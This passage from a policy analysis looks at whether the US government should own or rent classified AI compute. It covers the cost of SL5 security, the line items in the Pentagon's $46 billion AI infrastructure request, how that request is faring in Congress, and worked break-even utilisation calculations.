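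There is no good public estimate of what SL5 would add to the cost of a training site. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year, so a hypothetical 10% increase would be $850 million. If a theft would do $5 billion of damage, the extra security would be worthwhile only if it cut the annual chance of a theft by at least 17 percentage points. If the damage would be $50 billion, because a rival military got the model, a cut of 1.7 points would be enough. Most of the disagreement is about how much damage a theft would do, and a company that counts only its own losses will spend less on security than the government would like.

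Slower research could cost more than the building work. If the restrictions delayed each new model by three months, a developer might lose its lead to a competitor that hadn't adopted them. So developers are unlikely to accept SL5 for training unless the government requires it of all of them or pays for it. Limiting outgoing data and the number of people who can read the weights is much cheaper, and developers can do both at their existing sites.

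## Is it cheaper for the government to own classified compute or rent it?

Owning a chip is cheaper than renting one only if the government uses it often enough. For example, if a chip costs $10,000 a year to own and $3 an hour to rent, owning is cheaper when the chip is in use more than about 38% of the time. The Pentagon has asked Congress for $46.0 billion, mostly to buy and build its own AI infrastructure, but as of early December 2026 Congress looked unlikely to provide most of it.

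### What the $46 billion covers

Three figures for the Pentagon's plan are in circulation: $46.0 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. They should not be added together, because the two smaller figures are parts of the largest. The table uses the line items in the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). (The Defense Department now uses "Department of War" as a second name.)

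| Part of "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" | Type of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | Procurement | $29.5 billion |
| DISA | Procurement | $4.2 billion |
| DISA | Operation and maintenance | $12.3 billion |
| Total | | $46.0 billion |

The first line matches the "AI Arsenal" described in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. It would pay for SCIF-accredited data centres at several sites and their first AI chips. Officials also used "AI Arsenal" for the whole $46.0 billion in the Department of War's budget *Overview* (2026). Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request* treats the $4.2 billion line as the whole programme, though it is 9% of the total. The spy agencies' $9 billion request for chips appears to be separate.

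The budget papers give no chip count or unit price. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt for commercial capacity, the $33.7 billion for procurement would build about 890 megawatts, enough for roughly 440,000 chips at 2 kilowatts each. The real number would probably be lower, because the plan also includes computing centres overseas and containerised systems for troops in the field.

### The Pentagon's case for owning

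Officials mainly argue that the present approach is wasteful. Offices buy separate clusters of AI chips as they need them, which the Department of War calls "operationally inefficient and fiscally unsustainable". A shared system would avoid duplicate purchases and let the government negotiate as one large buyer. A Pentagon official told DefenseScoop that the new infrastructure would also support AI in the rest of the federal government. The additional users would help keep the chips in use.

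Sharing compute saves money because a larger group of users can keep more of the chips busy. But the Pentagon could also pool demand while renting, so these savings aren't a reason to own. The Navy already pools its cloud purchases under JWCC to get volume discounts.

Cheaper financing is a better reason to own. Suppose a site needs $1 billion of equipment that lasts five years. A government that borrows at 4% would pay about $225 million a year for it, while a company that needs a 10% return would have to recover about $264 million a year, or 17% more. That difference could outweigh a company's advantage in running the site.

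Owning the compute would also let the government decide when to install new chips and which agencies may use them, and keep a site running during a dispute with a cloud provider. The government would still depend on AI companies for their models, so owning the chips would not have settled the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic over Claude.

Defence Blog adds that commercial platforms may expose military data to foreign legal demands and to supply chains that the Pentagon can't fully audit. This is a weak argument against classified regions, which are already isolated and run by cleared US citizens. A government-owned site would probably use chips from the same suppliers.

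### What Congress has done so far

All $46.0 billion depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget bills by a simple majority. The Pentagon assumed in its budget that Congress would use it to provide $350 billion for defence, including the AI money.

Congress has moved much more slowly. In July the House adopted a $95 billion budget resolution by two votes, under a plan with $60 billion for defence (Mesa, 2026, *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*). The Senate did not vote on a resolution before the November elections. President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth then pressed for the full $350 billion before Democrats take control of Congress in January. By then, some Pentagon officials were reportedly working with committees on a smaller budget (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Mike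 Rogers, the Republican who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, said a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

Senate appropriators have tried to save part of the request by moving nearly $69 billion of it into the regular annual budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*, includes $40.6 billion for munitions contracts, $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system, $5.7 billion for F-35 aircraft and about $5 billion for drones and defences against them. If all of these count towards the $69 billion, they leave at most about $8 billion for everything else, so AI infrastructure could get only a small part of what the Pentagon wanted, or nothing.

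The appropriators also object to one-time money in principle. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* complains that the Pentagon had committed only half of its 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed it. It adds that stopgap funding laws, which keep the government open when Congress misses its deadlines, don't extend programmes funded this way. *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (Cole, 2026) proposed moving the expiry of one such law from 11 December 2026 to 19 March 2027. An extension would be unlikely to help the AI plan, because the plan would be new in 2027.

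The annual defence authorisation bill doesn't fill the gap either. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. That bill and the Senate committee's version cover the regular defence budget and leave out the $350 billion. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared two separate bills, and it isn't clear whether negotiators had agreed on a final text by early December.

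The bills do affect where data centres can go and how quickly officials approve cloud services:

- The 2026 authorisation act, which is already law, requires the Pentagon to consider energy and usage requirements for data centres on military bases. It also sets deadlines for officials who authorise cloud services, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Faster approvals would mostly help agencies that rent.
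- For 2027, the Senate Armed Services Committee wants a strategy and roadmap for private data centres on bases, and a study of how to offer commercial software services on classified networks.
- In the House, the Armed Services Committee rejected Democratic amendments on data centres, as E&E News' *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA* reports. A separate text, Garamendi's *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, would make the Pentagon send Congress a certification at least 90 days before it lets a company build or run a data centre. Its fate is unclear.

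### The case for renting

An agency that rents avoids the upfront cost of a building and chips, which is about $760 million for a 10,000-chip site at Epoch's commercial costs. A cloud provider can raise that money itself, and Amazon has already promised to expand its government regions at its own expense. If demand is lower than expected, the provider is left with the idle chips, although it will probably charge more to cover that risk.

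Renters can also switch to newer chips without having to sell the old ones. This advantage is smaller in classified regions, because new chips have been slow to reach them.

A shared region can serve agencies that are busy at different times, and one cleared staff can maintain the machines they all use. An agency that built its own site would have to hire its own team, which could more than double the cost per chip if the site were small.

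The main budget problem with renting is that the agency needs new money every year. The Pentagon generally pays for recurring services from its operation and maintenance accounts, which also fund training and repairs. In *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*, Lackey (2026) argues that the war with Iran has drained these accounts. The White House's emergency request in June included $17.3 billion for operating costs but no dedicated money for AI software. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells such software to the military and would benefit from more funding. But rented chips would compete for the same money, and a commander short of fuel might cut AI computing first.

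### The break-even rule

An owner pays for a chip whether or not anyone uses it, while a renter ideally pays only for the hours it uses. Owning is therefore cheaper when utilisation is higher than:

yearly ownership cost ÷ (rental price per hour × 8,760)

At $3 an hour, renting a chip for a full year costs $26,280. If owning it costs $10,000 a year, renting is cheaper only when the chip is used less than 38% of the time, or about 64 hours a week. Renting would therefore be cheaper for analysts who use their chips only during a 50-hour working week. If they could also run translations or other work overnight, owning might be cheaper.

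The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time. It divides the $10,000 as in the earlier example: $7,000 for equipment ($35,000 spread over five years), $1,000 for the building and $2,000 for operations. These figures are illustrative because no public source gives the real ones for classified chips.

| Case | Yearly ownership cost | Rental price per hour | Break-even utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
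| Starting assumptions | $10,000 | $3.00 | 38% |
| Chips last seven years | $8,000 | $3.00 | 30% |
| Chips last three years | $14,700 | $3.00 | 56% |
| Rental price is 50% higher | $10,000 | $4.50 | 25% |
| Rental price and ownership cost are both 50% higher | $15,000 | $4.50 | 38% |
| Chips wait one year for a building | $11,750 | $3.00 | 45% |
| Chips last three years and wait for one of them | $20,500 | $3.00 | 78% |
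| Ownership at Epoch's commercial cost | $17,000 | $3.00 | 65% |

**Useful life.** A chip can become uneconomic long before it breaks. Suppose each year's new chips do 40% more work per dollar, cutting the rental price of the same amount of work by 29% a year. The price then falls from $3.00 to $0.78 by the fifth year and averages $1.71. An owner who bought at the start would need 67% utilisation to break even, up from 38%. A renter gets these savings only if the provider installs the new chips in the classified region and passes on the lower cost.

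**Rental premium.** If the government owned classified chips, it would also have to pay for secure buildings and cleared staff, so a high rental price alone doesn't make owning cheaper. If those costs raise the rental price and the ownership cost by the same percentage, the break-even point doesn't move. The government gains from owning only if the provider's premium is larger than the government's own extra costs, for instance because the provider earns a high profit or has many idle chips.

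The provider's idle time has a large effect. If the provider and the government have the same costs, the rule becomes:

break-even utilisation = provider's utilisation ÷ (1 + provider's profit margin on cost)

If a provider keeps its chips busy 80% of the time and adds a 25% margin, owning is cheaper for the government only if it keeps its own chips busy more than 64% of the time. A provider that keeps its chips busy only 40% of the time has to charge twice as much, which lowers the break-even point to 32%. So the government gains most from owning when the existing classified regions are poorly used, provided it can keep its own chips busier.

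Construction delays do the most damage when the government buys chips before their building is ready. The Pentagon plans "concurrent construction" of the data centres and purchase of the first chips, according to budget text quoted by DefenseScoop. If a building is late, expensive chips could sit in storage. Buying the chips later avoids that loss, but the agency still has to rent compute or go without until the building is ready. El Capitan, the weapons laboratories' largest machine, took about five years from contract to completion.

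The rule also holds only if renters can stop paying when they don't need a chip. An agency that must have chips available at all times has to reserve them, and at $3 an hour it pays the full $26,280 a year for each chip even if it never uses it. Owning would then be cheaper at any level of use, unless the provider discounted the reservation by more than 62%. Amazon's advertised maximum discount of 79% would be enough, but it may not apply to AI chips, and JWCC restricts such commitments.

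### When a contractor owns the equipment

A third option is for a contractor to buy, house and run the equipment while the government pays for the capacity under a multiyear contract. The Pentagon's $46.0 billion request includes some "contractor owned contractor operated capabilities", though officials haven't said how much they would cost. Some of the $12.3 billion in operating money could be for them.

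If a contractor charges $12,000 a year for a chip that costs the government $10,000 to own, the break-even point against hourly rental rises from 38% to 46%. For the extra $2,000, the government avoids paying for the equipment up front and doesn't have to hire people to run it. The contract could also require the contractor to replace the chips after three years, though that would raise the price.

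The terms for ending the contract determine who takes the risk. If the government can leave after two years without a penalty, the contractor could lose up to $21,000 on each $35,000 chip and will want a higher price to cover that risk. If the government has to pay the $21,000 when it leaves, it takes almost the same risk as an owner. Long commitments can also crowd out other spending. The Senate Appropriations Committee warned, mainly about munitions, that multi-year contracts without enough money in the regular budget make it harder for the Pentagon to adapt. AI hardware goes out of date faster than most missiles.

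The Army is trying a version of this in which the government supplies the land. In November 2026 it offered companies long-term leases at nine bases, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood, to build commercial data centres and power plants. It won't consider proposals for a data centre without its own power supply (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*). An earlier call for ideas, which also covered manufacturing upgrades, drew about 200 proposals from industry (Myers, 2026, *The Army wants to build a better data center*).

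Building on a base could make a secure site cheaper, but the data centres would be commercial, so officials would still have to accredit any part that held classified data. The Army would also have to negotiate for computing capacity, because leasing out the land doesn't by itself give it any chips to use.

The government owns the supercomputers at the weapons laboratories, such as El Capitan, but contractors run the laboratories and operate the machines. Using contractors makes it easier to hire specialists, but the government still has to pay for the machines up front.

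### Which uses suit each choice

The next table applies the 38% rule to some of the uses discussed earlier. It assumes that the chips do no other work and that a provider has enough chips to rent out.

| Use | Share of the year in use | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons simulations that run day and night | 80% or more | Own |
| AI service used only in a 50-hour working week | 30% | Rent |
| One 85-day pretraining run a year | 23% | Rent |
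| One five-day fine-tuning job a year | 1% | Rent |
| Guaranteed reserve for a crisis | Very low | Own, or reserve at a large discount |

The pretraining row is the least realistic, because no provider is likely to have 65,000 classified chips free for 85 days. An agency that wanted to pretrain a model would probably have to own the cluster or commit to renting it for several years, and use it for other work the rest of the time.

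Many agencies would do best to own some chips and rent others. Suppose an agency always needs 100 chips, and needs another 200 for 20% of the time. Renting everything would cost about $3.7 million a year, owning all 300 chips would cost $3.0 million, and owning 100 while renting the other 200 when needed would cost $2.1 million. The agency should apply the rule to each additional group of chips, because applying it to the average use of all 300, which is 47%, seems to favour owning them all. Renting the extra chips fails if every agency wants them in the same crisis, so some of the 200 may still need to be reserved.

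By this test, the Pentagon's plan looks much too large to buy all at once. At Epoch's commercial cost and a rental price of $3, the government would need to keep about 65% of the 440,000 chips busy, or roughly 290,000 on average. Under the less favourable assumptions used earlier, Maven's busiest day during the war with Iran required an average of about 900 chips. Demand would have to be about 300 times that to justify the purchase on cost alone. Training and other uses would fill some of the gap, and Maven's use was growing very quickly, but the government could still build a few sites first and add more as those filled up.

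### The figures that would settle it

The most important missing number is the hourly rent for an AI chip in a secret or top-secret region. At $6, the break-even point in the basic example would be 19%, and the government should own most of the chips it uses regularly. The break-even point would rise to 57% if the rent were $2, and renting would then be cheaper for many ordinary office services.

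The Pentagon also hasn't published what it would cost to run its own sites, how long they would take to build, or how many chips it expects to buy. Without these figures, Congress can't tell whether $46.0 billion is a good price. A delay of a year or two could make owning cost more than renting.

Utilisation is the other large unknown. If the monthly reports that JWCC providers send to DISA are detailed enough, officials could use them to work out both utilisation and the rental price. They could then compare the cost of owning with real bills before the Pentagon ordered any chips.
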